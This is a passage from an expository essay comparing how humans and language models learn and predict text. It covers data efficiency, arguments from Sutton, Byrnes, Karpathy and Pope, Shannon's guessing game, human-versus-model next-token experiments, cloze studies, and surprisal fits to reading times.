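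The argument concerns what people start with, not the adult brain, which has far more connections than Llama has weights and may also fill with special cases over a lifetime of experience.

### The amount of language

People also get by on much less language. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, put an English-speaking child's experience at no more than 100 million words by the age of 12. Models such as Llama 3 train on as many as 15 trillion, which is 150,000 times as much. (They count words, while the usual figure for Llama is in tokens, so the true ratio is somewhat lower, though still above 100,000.)

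At a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 100 million words is about 11,000 hours of speech, or two and a half hours a day for 12 years. Reading 15 trillion words aloud without a break would take about 190,000 years.

This ratio alone doesn't show that children's learning algorithm is 150,000 times as efficient as a model's. Much of a model's training text concerns things no child learns, such as tax law and particle physics. Children also learn from seeing, touching and moving, not only from words. Evolution helps them too, though it can't supply English vocabulary or any fact about the modern world. Its help must take the form of biases that make the right conclusions easier to reach, and Zador suggests that inherited circuitry in the brain's language areas might provide such biases for syntax and words.

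The difference in the amount of data affects which solutions are useful. A child who hears an unusual construction twice has to generalise from two examples. A model's training data may contain it thousands of times, and Oh and Linzen report that models can sometimes memorise a passage after a handful of exposures. This memorisation makes their predictions less like a human reader's, as a later section explains. Experiments with child-sized training sets test how much of the data a model needs.

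### Limited time, computation and communication

Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits: people have little time to learn, one brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into another. He argues that these limits shape the problems people have to solve. A system without these limits faces less pressure to develop the abilities that help people cope with them.

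Humans have limited time to learn, and therefore limited data. Even the longest life provides less than a million hours of experience, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't survive long enough to see them all. This favours strong inductive biases, which let a learner reach the right conclusion from a few cases. It also favours a long childhood of exploration followed by an adulthood that uses what was learned, because information is more useful to someone who will have many chances to apply it. The developers of a language model can usually add more data instead, so pretraining puts little pressure on the network to learn slowly changing facts about the world from one or two examples. The network does face this pressure within a single passage, where it may have only a few sentences in which to work out who is writing and about what. If anything in a model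 learns as quickly as a person, it is most likely in-context learning.

Limited computation favours breaking a problem into parts and reusing old solutions. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every starting position, but the solutions fill an enormous lookup table and have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred move sequences and work towards subgoals such as completing one side, a method that fits into a short booklet. Griffiths describes this kind of economy as choosing a computation c to maximise

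E[u(x)] − cost(c),

where u(x) is the value of the outcome x and the expectation uses the probabilities that the computation itself produced. The second term is the price of thinking.

The cross-entropy loss has no such term. A standard Transformer applies the same number of layers to an easy token as to a hard one, and the loss does not reward it for using less of them. But the number of layers is finite, so a model still has to use its computation efficiently, as the cellular-automaton models of Finzi and colleagues did when compute was limited. Models share this limit with people more clearly than they share the other two, though in a different form. A person can stop and think about a difficult word, while a base model can do so only by writing more text.

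The third limit, on communication, gives people a reason to have language. Whatever someone learns dies with them unless they teach it, write it down or build an institution that preserves it. Some linguists think limited time for passing language on also explains why it is compositional, with the meaning of a phrase depending on its parts. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, so the copies have the same knowledge without having to communicate. A text predictor therefore doesn't need to invent language or teaching, but its training text already contains both. For instance, keeping track of what a textbook's reader already knows helps to predict the text that comes next.

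That example points to a gap in applying Griffiths's argument to language models. He explains why people developed certain abilities, but a model can acquire an ability from human text without having faced the problem that produced it. The three limits also can't explain on their own why only people ended up with textbooks, since, as he acknowledges, all animals face them.

### Learning without acting

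People learn much of what they know by doing something and seeing what happens, but a base model doesn't act during pretraining. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made this difference his main argument against language models in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He uses "world model" to mean something that predicts the consequences of actions, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. Its prediction doesn't affect which token comes next in the training text, so he denies that it has a goal in any substantive sense. It also doesn't learn when a conversation takes an unexpected turn, because its weights stay the same.

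Sutton bases his view of intelligence on animals. They learn to predict events and they learn by trial and error, but he sees no sign that they learn from examples of correct behaviour. An infant waving its arms has no examples of the right muscle commands to copy. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on the surface.

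Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. No individual could work out the whole procedure alone, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to basic learning. He may be right about intelligence in general, but his view is less convincing for a comparison with language models, because the abilities at issue (language, mathematics, explicit reasoning) depend heavily on what people learn from one another.

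His contrast between what people say and what happens is also too sharp. Predicting a news story or a results section, as in Yudkowsky's examples, partly means predicting events. But the text rarely provides a test of the model's own interventions. A record of other people's choices can show that those who took a medicine recovered without showing whether they would have recovered anyway.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel made a stronger objection. Reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications, both tasks with checkable results, but it could not have done so from random weights because the network would almost never have produced anything worth rewarding. Imitating people gave it a place to start, whether or not one calls the result a world model. This is a good answer to the claim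 that language models are a dead end. It gives less support to the idea that prediction alone builds the machinery of an agent, because the models in Patel's examples also learned from success and failure. Patel accepts that Sutton has identified real gaps, including the lack of continual learning.

### Bodily needs and social life

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the difference lies in motivation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the text is "a", the network becomes more likely to output "a" in the same context. Human brains don't work this way. Seeing someone skateboard helps a person predict what skateboarders will do, but to skateboard themselves, they still have to want to and then work out the movements. People often copy those they admire and avoid copying those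 they despise.

Byrnes traces these wants to innate rewards, which depend mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem. These rewards make food good when one is hungry and pain bad. Most people also have social drives that make fitting in rewarding. He imagines watching a man queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives would learn only that queuing leads to ice cream, but most people would also feel some sympathy for the man, or some urge to join him or keep away.

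Next-token prediction has no equivalent of an empty stomach or of being left out, but people who get hungry and lonely wrote much of the training text. Byrnes himself expects the desires, habits and beliefs that underlie human behaviour to "come along for the ride" when a model learns to reproduce that behaviour. For example, a model can more easily predict a story about a starving traveller if it represents how hunger changes what people notice and what they will risk.

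These traces could give a model much of the structure of human motivation, but they don't give it the same function. A person's hunger rises when the body needs energy and falls after a meal, whereas a model's representation of hunger becomes active when it is relevant to the text. This fits janus's distinction between a simulator and its characters, since a model could write convincingly about needs that regulate nothing in the model itself.

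Byrnes uses a hypothetical mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a model's competence comes from imitation. The proof is difficult, and a random network might produce it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with 0.1%, and a model after reinforcement learning with 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95%. His headline estimate is 99%, and he says the numbers are guesses. The scale favours his conclusion, since a user would care far more about the step from 0.1% to 30%.

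Patel disputes the division between imitation and reinforcement learning. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on the probability it gave the true one. This description is useful, but it understates the difference in feedback. Pretraining reveals the true token at every step, while a reward for a correct final result may supply, by Patel's estimate, only about one bit for tens of thousands of tokens. The description also doesn't address Byrnes's point that humans imitate because they want to.

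### What the comparison with evolution can support

Some AI safety researchers have used evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities. They argue that evolution was slow but produced human minds that learn much faster, and that civilisation then developed within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Training might likewise produce some inner process that learns faster than gradient descent. Pope (2023) rejects this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that animals carry out billions of steps of learning during their lives, and nearly all of it disappears when they die, while selection changes the genome only slightly. Human progress accelerated once culture began to preserve what individuals had learned. Gradient descent doesn't discard what the network has learned, so AI has no comparable loss to fix.

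Pope's case fits well with the genomic bottleneck, and it makes lifetime learning the better model for how weights change. Critics replied that evolution can still be useful evidence even if Pope has explained one episode of history, and some disputed his account of the human past. Byrnes argues that any process that generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them can go far beyond its starting point, as science does without any change in genes. He thinks current models can't accumulate what they find because most of it is lost when the context window ends. If he is right, the prediction of a jump doesn't depend on the evolution analogy that Pope objects to.

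Byrnes distrusts the comparison because evolution shaped human behaviour in two steps. It produced innate drives, which then shaped people's desires over their lifetimes. He expects the programmers of future brain-like AI to write the drives themselves, leaving only the second step. Even this one-step account is doubtful for current language models, because nobody writes their drives and whatever resembles a desire comes largely from their training text.

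Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, treats pretraining as a practical substitute for evolution. His essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025, reposted by MarketNews) describes it as one solution to the "cold start problem", which is that a network with random weights behaves too badly for reinforcement learning to improve it. But he doesn't think pretraining produces the same kind of mind as evolution. He calls language models "ghosts" and, in a description that *speaking with ghosts* quotes, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". In a later interview, which Willison quotes, Karpathy said he hesitates to take inspiration from brains because developers aren't running the process that made them.

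Patel, who also interviewed Karpathy, objected that pretraining is a different kind of process from evolution. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* recounts his argument that DNA holds a few gigabytes at most, so what evolution passes on must be closer to an algorithm for finding knowledge than to knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA is a remarkable compression and that it includes learning algorithms, but said that the aim is to build useful things, not animals. Patel's objection weakens the comparison between pretraining and evolution but strengthens Karpathy's claim that models are a different kind of intelligence. In-context learning complicates the objection, because pretraining produces some ability to learn as well as knowledge.

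Different origins can also produce similar mechanisms. Bats and birds evolved flight separately, but both have wings. Karpathy's image describes where models start in the space of possible minds, and he thinks further training could make them somewhat more like animals.

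## People and models in the same prediction game

Researchers can give people and language models the same unfinished passage and ask both what comes next. On ordinary web text, even small language models do better than people at this. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that human ability does not limit how well a model can predict text, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people and models predict in the same way.

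### Guessing letters and betting on them

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how much information a letter of English carries by having people guess the letters of a text. He reasoned that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without being able to state them. His players could choose from 26 letters and the space. In the version that teachers compare with training a language model, a player guessed each character once and got 89 of 129 right (69%). Most of the errors came at the start of a word or syllable, where more continuations were possible.

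In another version, the player kept guessing until the answer was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. On a passage of 102 characters, the player needed one guess for 79 of them and more than five for only eight. These numbers contain the same information as the text. Shannon imagined an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order and could therefore rebuild the passage from the numbers alone. If q_i is the share of characters that an ideal player gets on guess number i, the entropy H of the text per character lies between two bounds:

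Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

Suppose a player gets 80% of characters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. The bounds are then 0.40 and 0.72 bits. The upper bound is the correct value if every character is an 80–20 choice between two options. The lower bound is correct if 60% of the characters are certain and the other 40% are 50–50 choices between two options, since the player would get all of the first group and half of the second on the first guess. Both cases produce the same guess counts, so the counts can't distinguish between them.

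When Shannon's player knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time, which gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character on the entropy of English. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits. The lower bound strictly holds only for an ideal player, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that human shortcomings didn't invalidate it. He also tried the game in reverse, using samples of 101 letters. A player got 70 letters on the first guess going forwards and 66 going backwards, although guessing backwards felt much harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues later found that language models are also slightly worse at predicting text backwards.

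Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets, which also record how confident a player is. The player starts with a capital of 1 and divides it among the 27 characters. The stake on the true character pays 27 for 1, the player loses the rest, and the winnings become the capital for the next bet. If b_i is the fraction of the capital on the true character in round i, then after n rounds the capital is S_n = 27b_1 × 27b_2 × … × 27b_n. The estimate of the entropy is

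log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S_n = −(1/n) Σ log₂ b_i.

The right-hand side is the average surprisal of the true characters, so the betting game gives people the same kind of cross-entropy loss that models have. Someone who always spreads the money evenly ends with their starting capital and scores 4.75 bits, while someone who always puts half of it on the right character scores 1 bit.

In Cover and King's experiment, twelve people each spent about five hours predicting 75 characters from the biography of Thomas Jefferson that Shannon had used. *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1996) gives estimates of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character for individual players, and 1.25 to 1.35 bits when the players' results were combined.

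Computers of that period did worse. A model trained on more than 500 million words had reached 1.75 bits in 1992, and the best compression program that Kontoyiannis cites reached 1.46. He attributed the human lead to people's use of meaning and their memory for long stretches of text. Readers who know that a book begins with the words "The Bible" can be fairly sure it won't discuss manifolds, but the models of the time usually used only the last few characters or words. Before the era of large Transformers, a recurrent network that kept adjusting its weights as it read closed the gap, scoring 1.31 bits on the same 75 characters, about the same as the best human players.

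A 75-character passage is a very small sample, however. Kontoyiannis applied one automatic method to five such passages from Jane Austen's novels and got estimates from 1.25 to 1.84 bits. The choice of passage can therefore matter more than the choice of predictor, so a score for people on one text can't be compared with a score for a model on another.

### Guessing the next token

A comparison that was popular for some years, and appeared in a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, put human perplexity at about 12 per word and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would make people much better predictors. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences looked but made no predictions. The figure came from fitting a curve to the ratings and perplexities of several weak models,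 then extending it far beyond the data.

Shlegeris and colleagues instead built a website where people could play the prediction game used to train models. A player saw the start of a random document from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the most likely next token. The site then showed the true token, and the player guessed the one after it. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group, who earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses. The researchers left out the 6.3% of cases where the right answer was a line break or another token that players could not enter.

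| Predictor | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 60 players | 29% |
| The 38 players with at least 50 guesses | 30% |
| The 7 players with more than 500 guesses | 26% to 32% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 56% |

GPT-Neo-125M, a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference, since the seven most persistent players spent roughly five hours on the game and still scored about average. The human score is close to the 28% that Goldstein and colleagues found earlier using a podcast transcript, on which GPT-2 scored 36%.

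### From odds to perplexity

Top-1 accuracy depends only on a predictor's first choice, while the training loss depends on the probability assigned to the true token. A model outputs that probability directly, but a person can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, and can't give an honest probability for the true token after learning which one it is.

For their second game, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked players to compare two tokens. The player read up to 120 tokens of a document and saw two candidates for the next one, the true token and one generated by GPT-2 small. The player then chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first candidate was the true one. An answer of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The 54 participants made 1,640 comparisons at 120 positions in the text.

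Odds are enough to recover a probability because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. Let h(x) be the person's probability for token x, and let y be the true token. Dividing every probability by h(y) and adding up the results gives 1/h(y), so

h(y) = 1 / Σ_x [h(x)/h(y)].

Suppose there are only three tokens, and the person considers the second twice as likely as the true one and the third half as likely as the true one. The odds relative to the true token sum to 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the person's probability for the true token is 1/3.5, or 0.286. The surprisal is 1.81 bits and the perplexity is 3.5.

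With a real vocabulary, this sum has about 50,000 terms. Most of them are negligible, so the researchers asked about tokens sampled from GPT-2 small, which mostly produces likely ones. They divided each of the person's odds by g(x), the probability that GPT-2 would generate that token, to correct for some tokens being sampled more often than others. This technique is called importance sampling.

In the example, suppose GPT-2 gives the true token a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Dividing each token's odds by its probability gives corrected odds of 1/0.5 = 2, 2/0.25 = 8 and 0.5/0.25 = 2. GPT-2 generates the first token half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so the average over many samples is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, the sum of the original odds.

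A small sample that happens to leave out the second token gives an average of 2, which makes the person look like a much better predictor. The researchers had only about ten samples for each position. To see how large the error could be, they tested the method on models whose true loss they knew. With about 40 samples, it underestimated the loss by at most 0.5 bits. The error with ten samples may well be larger, but it would make the human players look better than they are.

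Using GPT-2 to supply the wrong answers causes another problem, because players can take advantage of knowing where those answers came from. A player who thinks GPT-2's tokens look just like real ones should answer 50% every time, even when one candidate is far more natural than the other. The researchers prevented this with the scoring rule. A player who gives candidate x probability p receives g(x) log p if x is the true token, and g(y) log(1 − p) if the other candidate, y, is the true one. Here g is the probability GPT-2 gives a token, and h is the probability the player believes it has of coming next. To the player, the chance of seeing x as the true token and y as GPT-2's is h(x)g(y), and the chance of the reverse is h(y)g(x). Both terms of the expected score therefore contain the factor g(x)g(y), which does not affect the best answer. The expected score is highest when p = h(x)/(h(x)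 + h(y)), the probability the researchers wanted.

People did clearly worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and the gap was much larger than 0.5 bits per token. As a rough check, Cover and King's combined estimate corresponds to a human perplexity of 49 to 67 per token, at about 4.5 characters per token. GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29 on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The texts differ, and Cover and King's players didn't have to predict capitals or punctuation, so these figures show only that a high human perplexity is plausible.

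### How far the comparison is fair

The players had never learned how GPT-2's tokenizer divides words. Someone who correctly expects "unhappiness" may still not know that the next token is "un". To see how much this mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the total. The gap in top-1 accuracy shrank considerably, so part of the models' lead may have come from their training on these tokens. But the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate much better than people do, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. In the perplexity game, restricting the analysis to whole words didn't change the conclusion.

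That game also has a weakness, because it penalizes overconfidence severely. Suppose a player compares the true token with ten others, all of which GPT-2 considers exactly as likely as the true one. If the player gives each of the ten a probability of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 each time, and the player's estimated probability for the true token is nine times GPT-2's. If the player is instead 99% sure of the wrong token in just one of the ten comparisons, the average odds rise from 0.11 to 10 and the estimated probability falls to a tenth of GPT-2's, which increases the player's loss on that token by 6.5 bits.

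Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and nobody could choose a probability between 90% and 99%. When the researchers rounded the models' answers more coarsely than the site did, the models' perplexity rose significantly while the human figure hardly changed. They conclude that people's high perplexity probably comes partly from poor calibration, meaning that the players' stated probabilities don't match how often they are right. Top-1 accuracy requires no probabilities, so it is better evidence that the models' advantage is real, though the perplexity game is closer to the training task.

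The models might also have seen the test documents during training. Shlegeris and colleagues compared the accuracy of GPT-Neo and GPT-J on passages from the Pile that the models had trained on with their accuracy on held-out passages. The results were nearly the same (48.1% and 48.3% for the smallest model, 57.9% and 58.0% for the largest), so memorised answers can't explain the models' lead.

A more fundamental difference is that people have had far less practice at this game than the models. When people call a program superhuman at chess or Go, they are comparing it with players who have trained for years and beaten many others. Five hours on a website is far less practice than that, and there are no professional token-guessers. The researchers think that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2 small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat substantially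 larger models. One of the researchers later described the original results as slightly overstated, but remained confident that people lose badly to the smallest base models in practical use.

Even a well-trained player would be held back by the breadth of knowledge the game requires. Web pages mention obscure places, products and football results, and Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that predicting them may take more memory than a person has. The comparison is still valid, since such knowledge lowers the loss, but a model could have a large lead over people because it has read more about these subjects, without being any better at following an argument.

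Both games also measure deliberate guesses. A reader's brain may form fast expectations that the reader can't put into words or percentages, and the games would then underestimate human prediction. Researchers can study such expectations through reading times and brain recordings, which are covered in later sections.

### Why a better predictor can be a worse writer

GPT-2 small predicts web text better than people do, though it writes worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting and writing are very different tasks. A coherent writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a good predictor has to give every plausible continuation the right probability. A model must therefore use some of its capacity on details that don't affect whether a text makes sense, such as how often a site puts two spaces after a full stop.

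A mistake that barely changes a model's prediction loss can also have a large effect on the text it writes. Suppose a model's probabilities are perfect except that it always gives 1% of the total to absurd tokens. Each true token then has 99% of the probability it should have, which adds only log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, to the loss, a hardly noticeable amount next to a loss of 4 bits. But when the same model writes 500 tokens, it will produce about five absurd ones on average, and the chance that it produces none is less than 1%.

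Mistakes do more damage in writing than in prediction, because a model that writes has to continue from its own mistakes, not from the true text. GPT-2 can therefore write poorly even though it predicts well. Conversely, a person who writes a good novel may be unable to predict which of five good words another novelist would choose.

Researchers looking for human-like machinery have sometimes hoped to find inside a model the same concepts that people use. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, proposed that models may become easier to interpret as they approach human ability and harder again once they exceed it. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that quite small models already exceed human ability at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. These models capture patterns in text that the researchers studying them don't know. Prediction scores can't show whether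 those patterns involve unfamiliar concepts or just a great many familiar facts.

### Selected passages and hard tokens

Average scores on web text could hide tokens that people predict better than models. LAMBADA tests for some of these using passages from novels. The player has to supply the last word of each passage, and the test includes only passages where people could guess that word after reading the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. A typical answer might be the name of a character last mentioned several sentences earlier.

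OpenAI gave human perplexity on LAMBADA as about 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3 without examples. Shlegeris and colleagues note that OpenAI cited no source for the human figure and suspect that it was an educated guess based on how the designers built the test. Human scores are high partly because the designers kept only passages that people could complete. A model would also do well on passages chosen because a model could complete them. GPT-3's result shows that in 2020 a strong predictor of ordinary text still had some trouble with words that depend on a wide context. These figures can't show whether the models of 2026 have overtaken people, because a perplexity of 1 is perfect and nobody knows where between 1 and 2 people are.

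People may also outperform models at predicting tokens that require several steps of reasoning. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues gave the MATH dataset, a collection of competition problems, as an example of a test on which some people still outperformed language models. That example may no longer hold, given the Olympiad-winning models that Patel described, but those models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

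A fair version of the prediction game needs a rule about how much thinking to allow. A human player who sees "3127, 53," can divide with a pencil before guessing "59", while a base model has to answer in a single pass. If the model may write out its working first, it is no longer predicting the next token of the document. A post-trained model's success at mathematics therefore doesn't show that its base model would have given the right answer a high probability straight away. Nor can we tell what a person would have guessed at reading speed from what they work out with a pencil.

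BrainBench (Luo et al., 2024) tests a simpler form of one of Yudkowsky's hard cases, predicting the outcome of an experiment. Experts and models are given two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one with altered results, and have to pick the original. A model's pick is the version with the lower perplexity, so the test uses its next-token probabilities directly. The models averaged about 81% accuracy and the experts about 63%.

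Even so, picking between two finished abstracts is much easier than producing the result from a description of the method. A model might also do well by combining many weak regularities in the literature, while an expert would reason about how the brain works. The scores are compatible with either approach. Forecasting elections and other future events is a different task, because no document yet contains the outcome and forecasters can look for new evidence until the event happens.

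### The spread of people's answers

The comparisons so far scored both people and models against the true next token. Another approach is to test whether a model's predictions match people's, even where both are wrong. In a cloze task, many people complete the same sentence, and the share who give a particular word is its cloze probability. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared these shares with the predictions of Pythia models of seven sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used the same sentences as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, each with at least 100 human answers.

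One of the sentences is "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People's most frequent answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest Pythia model's top five were "swarm", "bee", "h", "was" and "colony", where "h" and "was" may be the first tokens of "hive" and "wasp". The top two for a model with 160 million parameters were also "swarm" and "bee", but its third was "new", a common word after "a" that is unrelated to bees.

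Across all the sentences, larger models ranked the human answers more like people did. Jacobs and Grobol found a likely reason by comparing the models with a simple table of how often runs of up to five tokens occur in Wikipedia. The correlation with this table was 0.57 for the predictions of a 70-million-parameter model, 0.44 for those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and only 0.18 for people's answers. As models grow, they seem to rely less on which words often appear next to each other, and so become more like people in this respect.

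The match is still not close. The best model's probabilities correlated at 0.49 with the human shares, and words that three in four people had given received a probability of only about 0.25. The researchers scored only the first token of each human answer, but this can't explain the shortfall, because a first token is always at least as probable as any whole word that begins with it. Removing the words that no person had given and rescaling the remaining probabilities didn't eliminate the pattern.

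The model is not necessarily badly calibrated. A cloze task asks each person for one word, and Jacobs and Grobol suggest that people may not choose words in proportion to how strongly they come to mind. Suppose everyone believes that "hive" has a 40% chance of coming next and every other word has less. If they all give their best guess, the cloze probability of "hive" is 100%, and a model that gives it 40% looks underconfident even though its estimate matches everyone's. Cloze data thus reflect both what people expect and how they pick an answer, while a model's output reflects only the equivalent of their expectations.

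Model size also had less effect on the match in meaning than on the match in ranking. The researchers placed the words from each source in a common space of meanings and compared each word's 20 nearest neighbours. On average, people shared 48.7% of these neighbours with the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The fit to human answers levelled off during training, then declined at the end. Larger models also tend to predict cloze answers better but reading times worse, so which model is closer to people depends on the human behaviour measured.

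Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, compared the whole spread of people's and a model's answers instead of one word at a time. They used 55 short texts in which about 40 people had predicted each successive word, and drew 40 predictions from a model at the same points. Their measure, total variation distance, takes the absolute difference between people's and the model's shares for each word, adds these up and halves the total. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when there are no answers in common. If 60% of people predict "hive" and 40% "swarm", while the model predicts "hive" 30% of the time, "swarm" 40% and "new" 30%, the distance is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

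| Comparison with people's answers | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| After training on the original texts | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| After training on people's most common answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| After training on all of people's answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One half of the people against the other half | 0.443 | 0.443 |

The last row roughly indicates the best a model could do. Much of the distance between the two halves must be chance, because each half had only about 20 answers at each point, and two samples that small will differ even when they come from the same population. So relative to the disagreement among people, the models' true distance from people is probably larger than the table suggests.

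The predictions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, were much further from people's than those of GPT-2, a base model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size, training data and how the researchers obtained their predictions. The researchers instructed only Mistral to continue the text. Adding an example of the task to Mistral's prompt reduced the distance only slightly, to 0.784.

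The effects of further training are more informative because each model serves as its own comparison. Ordinary next-token training on the original texts, with one true continuation for each context, hardly changed either model. Training on what people had guessed moved both towards human behaviour, and for Mistral the full range of answers worked clearly better than the most common one. The loss was still a cross-entropy. For GPT-2, the researchers replaced the single correct word by the distribution of human answers,

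L = −Σ_w p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the share of people who gave word w and q(w) is the model's probability for it. For Mistral, they repeated each context once for every human answer, which has a similar effect. A network can thus learn to vary more as people do without any change to its architecture or to the form of its objective, provided that the training data contain people's guesses. The change had a price for Mistral, which became worse at factual questions with only one right answer.

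Language models are normally trained to predict what somebody wrote, not what people would guess comes next. In the top-1 game of Shlegeris and colleagues, people guessed right 29% of the time. A model that reproduced their guesses exactly would therefore probably predict text worse than GPT-2, and further training on text would make its predictions less like people's. Jacobs and Grobol found that larger models still came closer to people's answers, but the largest model they tested had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. It is unknown whether the predictions of those leading models are even closer to people's answers or further from them.

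## Predicting how people read

People spend less time on a predictable word even when they aren't trying to guess it, so reading times can reveal expectations that prediction games miss. Psychologists can compare a model's surprisal at each word with how long people take to read it. The two match fairly well on ordinary text, but beyond a certain point, the match gets worse as models get better at predicting text. Models also fail to predict most of the difficulty people have with confusing sentences.

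### Surprisal theory

John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 developed surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of processing a word w is proportional to its surprisal:

effort(w) ∝ −log p(w | preceding words).

Here p is the reader's probability, which nobody can observe directly. Because of the logarithm, small differences in probability between very unlikely words can predict large differences in reading time. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, point out that a drop in probability from 0.0099 to 0.0001 should slow readers as much as a drop from 0.99 to 0.01. Both are drops by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits. A cloze task with a hundred people can't measure the first drop, since even the likelier word would come up only about once. Language models give a probability for every word, so researchers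 use the models' probabilities in place of readers'.

Levy argued for surprisal theory by measuring how much a new word changes a reader's beliefs. Suppose a reader considers many possible structures for a sentence, each with some probability, and the next word rules out all but a few. If the remaining structures had a total probability of Z before the word appeared, then the word had probability Z, and the probability of each remaining structure is divided by Z. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones is therefore log(1/Z), which is the word's surprisal. If Z is 1/32, for example, both quantities are 5 bits. Levy interpreted this divergence as the effort of moving mental resources from one set of interpretations to another. The result holds for any kind of structure, so surprisal theory belongs to Marr's computational level.

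### Measuring the fit

Researchers collect reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word and when they jump backwards. Many studies use the same two datasets. Natural Stories contains self-paced reading times from 181 people for ten stories, about 10,000 words in all. The Dundee corpus contains eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials, about 51,500 words in all.

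Long words take longer to read whatever their probability. Researchers therefore start with a baseline regression that predicts reading times from word length, position in the sentence and similar factors. They then add the model's surprisal and calculate

ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it.

The log-likelihood is the log of the probability that the regression assigns to the observed reading times, so a larger ΔLL means that the model's surprisal is more useful for predicting those times.

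The regression fits the number of milliseconds per bit. If one model's surprisals were half of another's at every word, the fitted number would double, and both models would have the same ΔLL. ΔLL therefore depends on how surprisal varies from word to word, not on how high it is overall.

### Better predictors, worse fit

Until about 2021, studies found that models with lower perplexity fitted reading times better. These studies compared n-gram tables, which estimate probabilities from counts of short word sequences, with recurrent networks and small Transformers. Oh and Schuler (*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, 2022) found the opposite in 17 Transformers from three families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. In every family, the smallest model, with about 125 million parameters, fitted both sets of reading times best, and each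 increase in size made the fit worse.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, looked for the point in training after which models get worse at predicting reading times. They used eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers had trained all eight on the same text in the same order and saved copies at many stages. Most of the models fitted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, when size made no consistent difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, the fit was worse, and larger models fitted worse than smaller ones.

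They also trained eight models of 70 million parameters or fewer. Below a certain size, smaller models fitted reading times worse, so a network seems to need some capacity to develop human-like expectations. Oh and Linzen later plotted fit against prediction accuracy for Pythia models of many sizes and stages of training. As accuracy increased, the fit rose to a peak and then fell. The older studies had used models from the rising part of this curve, and the newer studies had used models from the falling part.

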